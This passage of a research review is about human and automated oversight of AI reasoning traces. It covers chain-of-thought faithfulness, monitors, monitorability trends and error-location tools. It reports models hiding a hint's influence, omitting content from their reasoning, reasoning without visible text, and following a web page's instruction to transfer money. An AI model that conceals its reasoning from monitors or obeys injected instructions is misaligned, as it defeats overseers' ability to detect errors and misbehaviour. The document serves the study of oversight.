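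A step can have zero advantage and still be necessary. Suppose a model always reads the clinic problem correctly and writes "2 × 6 = 12". The chance of reaching 36 is 100% both before and after that line, yet the total depends on the 12. Du and colleagues accept this because advantage measures whether a step changed the answer the model was likely to reach.

With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly at every step rose from 24% to 61%. The distinction weakens the paper's claim that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins, because V is based on answers the model reaches after writing out the rest of its reasoning. A high V at the start shows that the reasoning usually works, but the model may still need it. Testing that would require making the model answer without reasoning.

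A mistake that the model always makes is a bigger problem for an overseer, because a display that showed only high-advantage steps would hide it. If the model misreads the clinic problem every time, every rollout ends in 42 and every step has zero advantage, including the faulty one, whereas the afternoon sentence has an advantage of 0.5 towards 42 if the model misreads the problem half the time.

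Such errors were uncommon in these experiments. The wrong answer was likely from start to finish in 1% to 3% of incorrect responses with thinking mode off, and in 12.4% with thinking mode on.

With thinking mode off, a single step accounted for at least half the rise towards the wrong answer in 48% to 56% of incorrect responses. With it on, this happened in 24%, and the rise was gradual in 59%. It makes less sense to ask a reader to find the one step that caused a wrong answer when many steps contributed to it.

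### Can a model find the important steps by reading?

Du and colleagues also tested whether language models can identify consequential steps from the text. They used four models with up to 32 billion parameters as judges. They gave each judge the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked it to estimate the step's advantage. They then trained versions of the same four models as critics, using the measured chances from other traces.

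The table shows precision, the share of steps ranked most important that were consequential. The critics' figures cover their top 0.5% of steps. The judges' figures are upper limits, from rankings that flagged at least 100 steps.

| | Traces with incorrect answers | Traces with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judges without training | at most 19% | at most 10% |
| Trained critics | 55–60% | 8–16% |
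| Roughly the best possible with noisy measurements | 61–62% | 72% |

About 2% of steps were consequential. A critic's top five steps would include about three consequential ones in traces with incorrect answers, but fewer than one on average in traces with correct answers. On problems from a competition the critics hadn't trained on, precision was 55% to 72% for incorrect answers and 18% to 29% for correct ones.

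Models often settled on a wrong answer only in the step that stated it, so a critic could do well by choosing that step. This may explain part of the success on incorrect answers, but it would do little to help an overseer find where the reasoning went wrong.

The gap in the critics' performance between traces with correct and incorrect answers also depends on the outcome measured. When the researchers measured each step's effect on the probability of a correct answer, the critics did worse overall. But compared with chance, they did at least as well on traces with correct answers as on those with incorrect ones.

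Du and colleagues conclude that the text reveals only part of a step's importance. That fairly describes what these judges and critics could find, but the text may reveal more. The untrained judges improved with size, and much stronger models now exist. The critics improved little with size, which could mean that the text contains no more to find, but could also be because their training traces came from at most 150 problems.

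Wei and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different test. They asked models to rank the earlier parts of a trace that had mattered most to a later part, then deleted the top-ranked parts and measured how much less likely the later part became. On grade-school problems, the best of these rankings achieved 43% to 71% of AttriCoT's score, depending on which model had written the trace. AttriCoT has an advantage because it builds its rankings from the same kind of deletion the test uses. Even so, results from two quite different tests suggest that reading a trace is a poor substitute for intervening in it.

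### Would larger units be more faithful?

AttriCoT lets the user choose the units. It removes each one in turn and records how the log probability of every later unit changes. It then fits a linear model:

log probability of a later unit ≈ baseline + sum of the scores of the earlier units that are present

The method takes much less compute than resampling because it doesn't need rollouts; the model only has to score existing text. But it explains how the model came to write a particular text, rather than what else the model might have concluded.

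Wei and colleagues split each reasoning trace at blank lines and merged neighbouring steps until at most 100 units remained. A trace with 140 steps, for example, became 60 units of one step and 40 units of two. They set this limit to save computation, so it isn't evidence that 100 units describe a trace better than 140.

Larger units can reveal an influence that smaller ones miss. Suppose two consecutive sentences in a trace both include the fact that two nurses work in the afternoon, and a later line is "2 × 6 = 12". Deleting either sentence alone has no effect, but deleting both lowers the later line's log probability by 2, which makes it about seven times less likely. Each sentence therefore scores zero as its own unit, but the two together score 2 as a single unit. The larger unit is more faithful here because the two sentences provide the same information.

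AttriCoT can also remove pairs of units, but this improved its scores by less than 1% on grade-school problems. Redundancy could still be common. A trace with 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and the method samples about 100 of them, so the chance of sampling any particular pair is only about 2%. The linear model also can't represent cases where either of two units is enough.

Merging has its own cost, which is easy to see with advantage. The Q of one step is the V of the next, so the advantages of consecutive steps add up:

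advantage of a larger unit = V after its last step − V before its first step

If one step raises the chance of the final answer from 50% to 80% and the next lowers it back to 50%, a unit that contains both has zero advantage. The reader would miss a mistake and its correction, or a good idea that the model abandoned.

Merging neighbouring units may also hide the strongest links, because a link between two units no longer shows once they become one. Wei and colleagues found that one unit's influence on another fell steeply over the first few steps between them, then levelled off, so many of the strongest links are between close neighbours.

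No choice of unit removes all redundancy. A model may repeat a result 50 steps later, take a fact directly from the prompt, or compute something internally without relying on the text. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which someone deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answered 12, perhaps because it had memorised the fact. If so, deleting a whole paragraph containing that step wouldn't change the answer either.

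Larger units are therefore more faithful when neighbouring sentences jointly support a later step, but not in general. To test for this, a designer could delete two sentences separately and then together, and merge them into one unit only if deleting both has a much larger effect than the two separate deletions combined.

### Does it matter whether a valid step drove the answer?

Barez and colleagues argue that a readable trace isn't enough to explain a model's answer without further tests. Besides the hint experiments, they cite cases where researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. Older models often picked that letter for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. They also cite silent corrections, such as a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16,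 then uses the correct length, 13, without comment.

They suggest that part of the cause is that a model processes information along many routes at once, while a trace presents a single sequence of steps. They note that the evidence for this comes mostly from smaller models. They also mention experiments in which models solved more problems when allowed to write meaningless filler before answering. So even if a model does worse without its trace, that doesn't prove that the trace's content helped.

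The paper argues that researchers often overlook these problems. GPT-4o classified 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers using extracts, and labeled 217 as relying on traces being faithful for a method or safety argument. Among 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

One objection is that faithfulness is too high a standard, since people also invent reasons for their decisions. Barez and colleagues answer that people in important roles can be questioned and their answers checked against documents and other evidence. They add that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers can inspect a model's internal activity in ways they can't inspect a person's thoughts.

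A stronger reply is that a reader can check a step even if it didn't affect the answer. The paper gives the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook knowledge. The explanation is unfaithful, but it can help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues accept that such explanations are useful, but warn that they could hide systematic errors and lead doctors to trust the model too much.

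Which side is right depends on whether a valid argument settles the question. In mathematics it does, because valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion.

Questions of judgement are different because a model can often make a reasonable case for more than one answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, and the online community had clearly decided that they had. Without a hint, the model sided with the poster 37% of the time. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, it did so 95% of the time. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it.

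In one pair of responses, the model discussed the same facts at length and reached opposite conclusions. When the prompt included the hint, the response mentioned the expert only near the end, after several paragraphs about intentions and consequences. A reader could check each point in those paragraphs without learning that the hint had largely determined the answer. Similarly, a doctor might confirm that the symptoms fit the model's diagnosis without learning why the model chose it over another that fits equally well.

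The reply also requires the reader to check every step the conclusion logically depends on, and causal tests can't identify those steps. A planning sentence may change how the model proceeds but contain nothing that could be true or false. A line of arithmetic may have zero advantage because the model always writes it, and still make the answer wrong.

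## How much of the reasoning does an automated monitor need?

A long agent run can take about three hours to read, so an overseer doesn't have time to check every step a conclusion depends on. Developers therefore use monitors, programs that read the runs first and pass only some cases on to the overseer. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one advanced AI agent now typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it writes to plan them.

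When a monitor flags a response, the system can block it, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review, according to the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). If a person does the review, they see only what the monitor flagged, so they never see the errors it missed.

What a monitor looks for also matters. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, and includes ordinary mistakes among the things to detect. The position paper is mostly about intent to misbehave. A monitor good at finding bad intentions could still approve the clinic answer, because a model that loses track of an absent nurse writes nothing suspicious.

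### What reaches the person

A monitor can give a whole trace one score, flag particular steps or score every token. A person can use a whole-trace score to decide which trace to open, but not where in it to look. A flagged step gives them a claim to judge, and software can show token scores as highlights, such as a mark on the "3" in "3 × 6".

An invented example shows how these differences affect human reading time. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs, of which 100 contain a serious mistake, and a monitor flags 80% of the flawed runs and 5% of the sound ones. People then have 575 runs to review, 80 flawed and 495 sound. If the monitor only scores whole traces, and each takes three hours to read, the reading takes 1,725 hours. If it also picks out one section of about 280 tokens in each flagged run, and the section makes sense on its own, the reading takes less than ten hours.

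That saving is useful only if the monitor flags the right text. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, AI monitors that saw the whole solution named the exact faulty step in 26% of flawed solutions. At that rate, a person who read only the flagged text would see the real mistake in about 26 of the 100 flawed runs, however good their judgement. A section covers more text than a step, so the true figure might be higher, but agent runs are also much longer than physics solutions, which could lower it.

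People's own misses come on top of the monitor's:

share of errors caught = share the monitor flags × share of those the person confirms

At the detection rates in Park and colleagues' experiment, people reading the 80 flagged runs that are flawed in full would confirm about 55 if the mistakes were contradictions and 32 if they were omissions. They would also wrongly object to about 77 of the 495 sound runs. They could confirm more errors than this, because the errors a monitor flags may also be the ones people find easy. In that case the monitor adds less than it seems to, since the harder errors stay in the runs nobody reads. A random sample of 100 of those 9,425 runs would have only about a 19% chance of including any of the 20 flawed ones.

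Testing the monitor alone therefore can't show which unit is best for the monitor and its human readers together. That requires giving people the monitor's output in each unit and counting the errors that neither the people nor the monitor catch. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, highlighting made readers faster but led them to accept more wrong answers, so a monitor's output could also make people miss errors.

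False alarms matter much less when no person is involved. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can be useful if the model can easily produce another response. A single score for the whole trace is enough to decide whether to request one. The location of an error matters when somebody has to read or repair the trace.

### Actions, reasoning or both

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, notes that a monitor can review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. The reasoning can explain why the agent took an action that looks ordinary. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The transfer alone might look like any other payment, but the sentence shows that the instruction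 came from a web page instead of the user.

They cite experiments from 2025 as evidence that monitors with access to reasoning could catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only actions. This advantage depends on the model writing down reasoning that reveals the misbehaviour. Checking actions can also expose errors that the text conceals. In the food order described earlier, a monitor that read only the agent's log would have made the same mistake as the participant who believed the log.

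More recent evidence suggests that actions alone are becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, monitors that read only actions missed more of recent models' behavior than of earlier models'. This is a reason to give monitors the reasoning too, but the monitors in that test never saw it, so the test doesn't show how many of the missed cases it would have revealed.

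### When the reasoning has to be in the text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might contain what a monitor needs. A model may have to write down its reasoning to do the task, or it may simply tend to write it down. They call these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud, and consider necessity more dependable.

The argument for necessity comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed series of layers in one direction, so a result from a late layer can't go back to an earlier one for more work. The model can get around this by writing a token, which it then reads from the first layer onwards. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

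The paper acknowledges that this argument has limits. The argument shows that some of the reasoning is in the text, but other relevant reasoning may be missing. It also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, although models learn from human writing and so tend to use words as people do. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning. The same is true of many mistakes. Misreading "one is absent in the afternoon" doesn't take many steps, so a trace can lead to 42 without any sentence about how many nurses are present.

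A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A monitor looking for mistakes can still catch a wrong total by working out the answer itself, but a monitor that has to establish why the model acted depends on the written reasoning.

A longer trace can both help and hinder a monitor. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but 凤凰网 reports that they still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This suggests that a longer trace gives a monitor more chances to see something relevant, although the test covered only explicit instructions and doesn't measure how often models omit things in ordinary use. But false alarms also add up over more steps, and a person has more text to search if the monitor doesn't mark where it found a problem.

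Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer with no written working. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A model may therefore no longer need to write down the calculations that could once have revealed an error in such a problem.

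Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, writing with 14 co-authors, studied where such changes come from. The OpenAI team used two indirect measures:

- Capability without a chain of thought, which is how well a model does when it can't write out its reasoning
- Controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning text on request

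If a model scores high on the first measure, reasoning without a trace, its trace may omit reasoning that mattered. If it scores high on the second, controllability, the content of its trace is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. The team found that better text prediction and some changes of architecture improve reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The team calls both measures imperfect. One reason is that a model that could reason without a trace may still write all its reasoning down. The team still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

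This is less reassuring than OpenAI's March 2026 paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which reported low controllability across leading models. The findings are compatible because a low level can rise, but the reassurance may not last. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. In later tests, AISI found many of the relevant properties weakening, some faster than it had anticipated. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also reported lower monitorability in recent models.

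Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results and to consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) cites safety researchers who say that Astra reasons less in visible text, and notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where unwanted behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

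### Paragraph hints and token hints

When a trace does contain the error, a monitor may find it more easily in one unit than in another. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a detector built to find errors without dividing a solution into steps. Four language models marked the wrong fragments in solutions by GPT-4o mini, and the researchers combined the marks into a score for each token. The researchers then used about 49,000 of these examples to train small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to estimate the probability that each token is part of an error.

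For the test, GPT-5 and o3 marked the errors. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of marked tokens that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong tokens that are marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On flawed solutions to a set of 500 competition problems, the largest detector scored 65%, compared with 55% for QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model four times its size, and 71% for o4-mini. In sound solutions, the detector left 98.7% of tokens unmarked, which means it marked about 13 per 1,000. At the same rate, a sound agent run of 65,000 tokens would contain about 840 marked tokens, and a person would have to check them to learn that nothing was wrong.

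Min and colleagues also compared TokenHD with a 72-billion-parameter process reward model, the kind of monitor that scores each step. It scored only 35% on the same problems, but to compare the two, the researchers gave every token its step's score. If a step has 50 tokens and the error covers 10 of them, a perfect step monitor would mark all 50, for a recall of 100%, a precision of 20% and an F1 of 33%. The step monitor's low score may therefore be a poor measure of how well it finds faulty steps. The difference in unit is less likely to explain its scores on science and finance questions, which were between 8% and 14%.

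A fairer comparison tests whether knowing an error's location helps somebody correct it. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini its own wrong solutions and up to three attempts to fix each one. Without a hint, it was told only that the answer was wrong. Step hints marked whole paragraphs, token hints marked shorter stretches of text, and a third kind of hint marked the errors that GPT-5 and o3 had identified.

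| Hint | Corrected on the first attempt | Corrected within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No location | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect tokens | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| Reference errors | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The paper gives no sample size for this experiment, but all eight percentages fit a sample of 236 solutions. The last column would then represent 40, 45, 47 and 48 corrections, so the difference between paragraph hints and token hints would be two solutions.

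A difference of two solutions out of 236 is not statistically significant. The model worked on the same solutions with each kind of hint, so the right test counts only those it corrected with one kind but not the other. The evidence for token hints would be strongest if the model corrected the same 45 solutions with both kinds and two more with token hints alone, but even then an exact test gives p = 0.5.

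Min and colleagues describe both kinds of location hint as significantly better than no hint. With 236 solutions, the improvement from paragraph hints can't be significant at the usual 5% level, because even the strongest possible case, five extra corrections and none lost, gives p = 0.06. The improvement from token hints would be significant only if the model, when given them, failed on at most one of the 40 solutions it had corrected without a hint. That is unlikely if its answers vary much between runs.

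The first-attempt results are more encouraging for token hints, which led to 27 corrections, compared with 21 for paragraph hints. An overseer who has only one chance to fix an error may care more about these results. But the difference would be statistically significant only if every solution corrected with paragraph hints was also corrected with token hints.

The experiment is also a weak test of units because the model failed to correct about 80% of its solutions even with the reference errors marked. The model's main difficulty was repairing mistakes, so more accurate locations could not help much. The paper reports that token hints achieved 98% of the result obtained with reference errors marked, but by the same calculation, giving no hint achieved 83%. GPT-4o mini is also an old model, and a stronger one might make better use of a precise location. The paragraph hints came from pooling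 TokenHD's token scores, so the experiment compares two ways of displaying one detector's findings. It does not test a detector built to judge steps, which might do better.

TokenHD's accuracy hardly changed with solution length. The largest detector scored 61% on solutions under 500 tokens, 64% on those of 500 to 1,000 tokens, and 64% on longer ones. But the longest group included everything over 1,000 tokens, while the long traces that He, Li and colleagues divided into sections averaged more than 4,000.

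Changing the subject or the model that wrote the solutions made a much larger difference. The detector was trained on mathematics solutions by GPT-4o mini. It scored 49% and 41% on two sets of programming problems solved by the same model, and 22% and 28% when Gemini 2.0 Flash had written the programs. Adding programming examples from both models to the training data raised all four scores to between 57% and 74%. Before relying on a monitor's marks, an overseer should therefore test it on the kind of task and the model it will monitor, whatever unit it uses.

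### Text for models and text for people

TokenHD can also combine its token scores into a score for a whole solution. In another experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote ten new solutions to each problem it had got wrong, and the detector chose one. Choosing by the average error probability of all tokens gave a correct solution 31.8% of the time. Using only the tenth of tokens with the highest error probabilities raised this to 34.3%. The best method used only the token with the lowest error probability and was right 35.2% of the time. A majority vote among the ten solutions was right 25.8% of the time.

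The three scoring methods perform similarly, but the best one shows that a signal useful to a program can be of little use to a human reader. A program can rank ten solutions by their safest tokens, but highlighting those tokens wouldn't show a person where any of the solutions went wrong.

A related mismatch appears when models are trained on reasoning traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. They trained each model separately on several kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's original traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written after the answer, and short correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. The original traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four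 models, and the program's traces were among the least effective.

The researchers then showed the reasoning to 100 people, 25 for each kind. Each participant read and rated five examples. The table gives three of the questions. The first two rows show agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Original traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
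| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People found the original traces the hardest to follow and the most demanding, although most of the models performed best when trained on them. The program's traces showed the reverse pattern. The paper calls the ratings medians, but values such as 3.46 must be averages, because the median of 25 people's ratings would be a rounder number.

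The second row matters most for designing a display. Participants who read summaries reported fewer gaps than those who read the original traces, although a summary in under 100 words leaves out most of a long trace. Each group saw only one kind of reasoning, so nobody could compare a summary with its source, and people seem to have rated how complete the text felt. An overseer who relied on that feeling would be most confident in the summaries, even though they leave out the most.

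Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and produce separate explanations for people. Their evidence supports separating traces from explanations, but it has little bearing on oversight because participants rated the text and didn't look for errors. All the questions came from one dataset. Also, text that trains a small model well isn't necessarily the text in which a monitor finds the most mistakes.

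A better reason for a monitor to keep the original trace is that training a model to write traces that are pleasant to read could make them a less faithful record of how it reached its decisions. Korbak and colleagues warn that this might happen if developers reward the model for shorter reasoning, valid steps or a particular style. The same risk applies to the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, if developers use them to train the model that writes the trace as well as the monitor that reads it. Showing traces to the people who rate answers could also have an indirect effect, because their preferences feed into later training. Korbak and colleagues add that such training might make models reason more safely, so they call for research on the trade-off rather than a ban.

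An AI monitor may also be able to interpret a trace that is unintelligible to humans, a possibility Emmons and colleagues suggest studying. If it can, the trace would still be useful for automatic blocking, but a person reviewing a flag would have to rely on the monitor's translation and couldn't check it against the original.

Even with ordinary English, the monitor's output needs a reliable link to the source. When Min and colleagues asked language models to copy out the wrong fragments of a solution, only 64% of the copies matched the original wording exactly, with rates ranging from 27% for the weakest model to 96% for the best. Most mismatches were small changes to formulas or line breaks, and another model restored 98% of the fragments to the original wording. Without that repair, software couldn't have highlighted about a third of the errors the models reported.

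## Can an overseer read an outline first and the details only where needed?

A monitor searches the whole trace and tells a person what to read. Overseers who have no monitor, or don't trust the one they have, can choose for themselves from an outline:

1. Read a short summary of each section of the trace.
2. Choose the sections that look suspect.
3. Read the individual steps in those sections.
4. Check the doubtful steps against the question, a source or a fresh calculation.

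In coarse-to-fine review, an overseer reads an outline of the trace first and opens the details only where needed. This saves time and, unlike a summary alone, still lets the overseer read the original wording.

The method assumes that the outline shows the overseer where to look. In the clinic problem, the outline "morning, afternoon, total" gives no reason to open the afternoon section. The outline "24 in the morning, 18 in the afternoon, 42 in all" contains a clue. The ratio of 24 to 18 is the same as that of 8 to 6, so the same number of nurses must have worked both shifts. But spotting this takes more thought than reading the afternoon sentence.

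### How accurate must the screening be?

All the numbers in this example are invented. A trace has 200 sentences in 10 equal sections, and one section contains an error. Reading a sentence takes 5 seconds, so reading the whole trace takes 1,000 seconds. An overseer who reads the whole trace catches the error 80% of the time.

A coarse-to-fine reader spends 10 seconds on each of the 10 summaries, then opens two sections of 20 sentences each. That takes 100 + 200 = 300 seconds. If the faulty section is one of the two 60% of the time, and the reader is as good as before at spotting an error in an open section, the catch rate is

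0.6 × 0.8 = 48%

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the overseer uses the 700 seconds saved. Suppose there are more traces than anyone has time to read, so the overseer moves on to the next one.

| Review method | Errors caught per trace | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 80% | 2.9 |
| Screening that finds the faulty section 20% of the time (no better than chance) | 16% | 1.9 |
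| 30% of the time | 24% | 2.9 |
| 60% of the time | 48% | 5.8 |
| 90% of the time | 72% | 8.6 |

Screening breaks even at 30%, the time it takes divided by the time for full reading. A reader could also reach 30% by ignoring the summaries and spending the 300 seconds on three sections chosen at random, so below that level using the outline is worse than reading at random.

The required accuracy can be much higher when the overseer must give a verdict on a fixed set of traces and a missed error is costly. Let s be the screening accuracy, q the share of traces with an error, and L the cost of a missed error, measured in seconds of reading time. Coarse-to-fine review is cheaper than full reading if the time saved is worth more than the extra misses:

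700 > 0.8 × (1 − s) × q × L

If one trace in ten has an error and missing it is as bad as 10 extra hours of reading, s must be above 76% for coarse-to-fine review to beat full reading. If a miss is as bad as 100 extra hours, s must be above 97%. With the 60% screening in the example, coarse-to-fine review is better than full reading only if a miss is less bad than about 6 extra hours, and better than not reading the trace at all only if a miss is worse than about 1.7.

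The model favors screening by assuming that a reader can judge each section on its own. A reader who opens section 7 may need something from section 3 to judge it, and must then either read more or risk missing errors. Errors that involve two sections, such as a contradiction between them, are even harder to catch because the reader has to open both, and two sections chosen at random would be the right pair only 1 time in 45.

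### ReasonDiag

*When the Chain Breaks* introduces ReasonDiag, a tool for this kind of review. Its designers first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who looked for errors in a sample trace. Some started by judging the plan, some started with the key assumptions and results, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. The users complained that traces were too long and had no summary, and that they lost track of what supported a conclusion once the model started correcting itself. They searched the web to check facts, and wanted software to flag possible errors.

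ReasonDiag prepares a trace in several stages:

1. Software splits the trace into sentences, and GPT-5 labels the role of each, such as planning, calculating or checking.
2. GPT-5 decides which sentences make a claim that someone could verify.
3. For each of these, it picks out the earlier sentences that the claim relies on. The links form a premise tree.
4. Loki, a fact-checking program, searches the web for evidence about each claim. If the evidence is missing or conflicting, ReasonDiag flags the claim as an error.
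5. GPT-5 translates each claim and its premises into formulas, and a logic program called Z3 tests them.

As the paper describes it, the logic test uses Z3 to check whether the premises and the conclusion can all be true together. An argument with a missing premise will often pass this test. For example, "the bicycle belongs to someone else" and "the man is stealing it" are compatible, even though the second doesn't follow from the first. The paper's claim that any small leap or unstated assumption fails the test would hold if Z3 instead checked whether the conclusion must be true given the premises.

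The reader sees three linked views. The overview places every step along a line, marks suspected errors in red and draws red arcs from each one to the later steps that depend on it. The section view lists short section labels, with a circle for each step beside them. Clicking on a red circle shows the evidence against a factual claim, or the premises of a doubtful inference. The third view is the original text.

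The section labels are only two to five words long, such as "Define approach". They describe a section's purpose but not its conclusion, so readers rely mostly on the red marks to decide where to look. The quality of the screening therefore depends mainly on the error detector.

To test the detector, the researchers had ten annotators label errors, sentence by sentence, in 13 of the long traces that He, Li and colleagues had divided into sections. Of the 2,030 sentences, 1,171 made a verifiable claim. ReasonDiag doesn't check the other 42%, which is sensible for remarks like "this seems reasonable" but could cause it to miss a badly chosen plan. The table compares ReasonDiag with GPT-5 given a simple instruction to judge whether each sentence is wrong.

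| Average over 13 traces | Flagged sentences that were wrong (precision) | Wrong sentences flagged (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 30.6% | 80.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 with a simple instruction | 43.2% | 65.8% | 47.0% |

The designers accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed errors, since a reader can dismiss a false alarm but may never find an unmarked error. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence that ReasonDiag misses fewer errors is weak. Its recall was higher on seven traces, equal on three and lower on three, and the average difference could easily be due to chance.

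About 44% of the false alarms came from errors that spread through the premise tree. In one trace, a run of 18 flagged steps began with a single true statement about sums of consecutive integers, which the fact checker had flagged because it mistook evidence about a similar claim for a refutation. ReasonDiag's designers point out that a reader can trace such a run to its origin and dismiss it with one check. The reader still has to deal with the other 56% separately.

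Two case studies show how the links can help. A mathematics undergraduate examined a 97-step calculation by selecting the final answer and following the red links backwards, and found a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. A doctoral student examined the model's reasoning about a baseball statistics question, in which the model first wrote that it wasn't sure of a figure and later used it as an established fact. A reader who opened only the later section would have seen no sign of the earlier doubt.

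The researchers also interviewed 16 people from a university after each had seen a demonstration, practised, and used the tool on two traces. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the tool an average of 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. The display of how errors spread got 5.44, and one participant said that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps were connected. Another said finding the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning.

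The interviews do not establish the paper's conclusion that ReasonDiag helps people find errors better than plain text does. No group read the same traces in plain text, and the results are ratings and comments rather than detection rates. In several experiments described earlier, people preferred the format that led them to worse decisions. A better study would compare plain text, plain text with ReasonDiag's red marks, and the full tool. This would also show whether any benefit came from the detector or the display.

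Coarse-to-fine review also requires access to the detailed reasoning. The paper reports that in March 2026, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed users the original reasoning, while Anthropic gave it to developers but showed users a summary. OpenAI, Google and xAI provided summaries at most, so a reader who opened a suspect section would find only a more detailed summary.

### Proofs written in levels

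Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried a similar arrangement for proofs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport turned to it after getting lost in "a maze of details" in ordinary written proofs, according to *How to Write a Proof*. Lamport's *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011) describes a method that replaces continuous prose with a hierarchy. The top level contains a few claims and a last step that derives the theorem from them. Each claim has a proof in the same form one level down, and so on until the steps are simple.

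The top level of such a proof is an argument that someone can check, unlike ReasonDiag's section labels. In an example from *Hierarchical proofs*, a guide to the proof-checking program TLAPS, the last step turns green because the claims above it are enough to prove the theorem. Those claims are still yellow because nobody has supplied their proofs.

For the clinic problem, the top level might read, "They see 24 patients in the morning. They see 18 in the afternoon. So they see 42 in the day." If the last step were wrong, a reader could reject the answer without opening either proof. Since it is correct, any mistake must be in the proof of one of the first two claims, and the reader has to open both. Lamport's method therefore organises a complete check but gives no reason to skip part of it.

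Lamport presented hand-checked hierarchical proofs as a compromise between prose proofs, which are easy to write but prone to error, and machine-checked proofs, which were then very difficult to write. The case for the method is based largely on Lamport's own twenty years of experience using it.

Structured proofs, which the mathematician Uri Leron proposed in 1983, use a related format. The first level summarises the main ideas, lower levels fill in the details, and passages between levels explain why the proof proceeds as it does. *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) tested this format on 300 mathematics students from leading American universities. Each student read one of two proofs, one using familiar calculus and the other using less familiar ideas about prime numbers. The proof was in either the ordinary or the structured format, and students answered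 questions without looking back at it.

| Correct answers | Familiar method, ordinary | Familiar method, structured | Unfamiliar method, ordinary | Unfamiliar method, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a good summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Adapt the idea to a new problem | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Explain how the proof justifies or uses a claim | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

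Only two differences were statistically significant. Structured proofs helped students recognise a summary of the calculus proof (p = 0.043) but made them worse at applying the prime-number proof to an example. The paper gives p = 0.034 for the second result, although the percentages and group sizes imply about 0.004. With nine questions, one result at 0.043 could easily be chance, so the harm is better established than the benefit.

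Interviews with 18 other students suggest why. Fourteen complained that the structured proofs jumped around, because they had to remember a claim from one level while looking for its justification in another. The summary helped some students who already knew the method, but others understood it only after reading the level below. An outline may therefore be least helpful with unfamiliar arguments, where an overseer most needs guidance.

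These students had little practice with the format, and nobody asked them to find a mistake, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about oversight. Software could reduce the jumping by opening each step in place, as expandable argument maps do, but that may not be enough. Fuller and colleagues cite a study of on-screen proofs that highlighted logical links and offered explanations on request. Students who used these proofs did no better on tests than students who read ordinary text.

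There is better evidence for putting the conclusion first. *Organization and Comprehensibility in Scientific Proofs* (Dee-Lucas and Larkin, 1990) reports three experiments with 70 undergraduates, which suggest that a text is harder to understand when the proof comes before the principle it proves.

### Letting an opponent choose the claim

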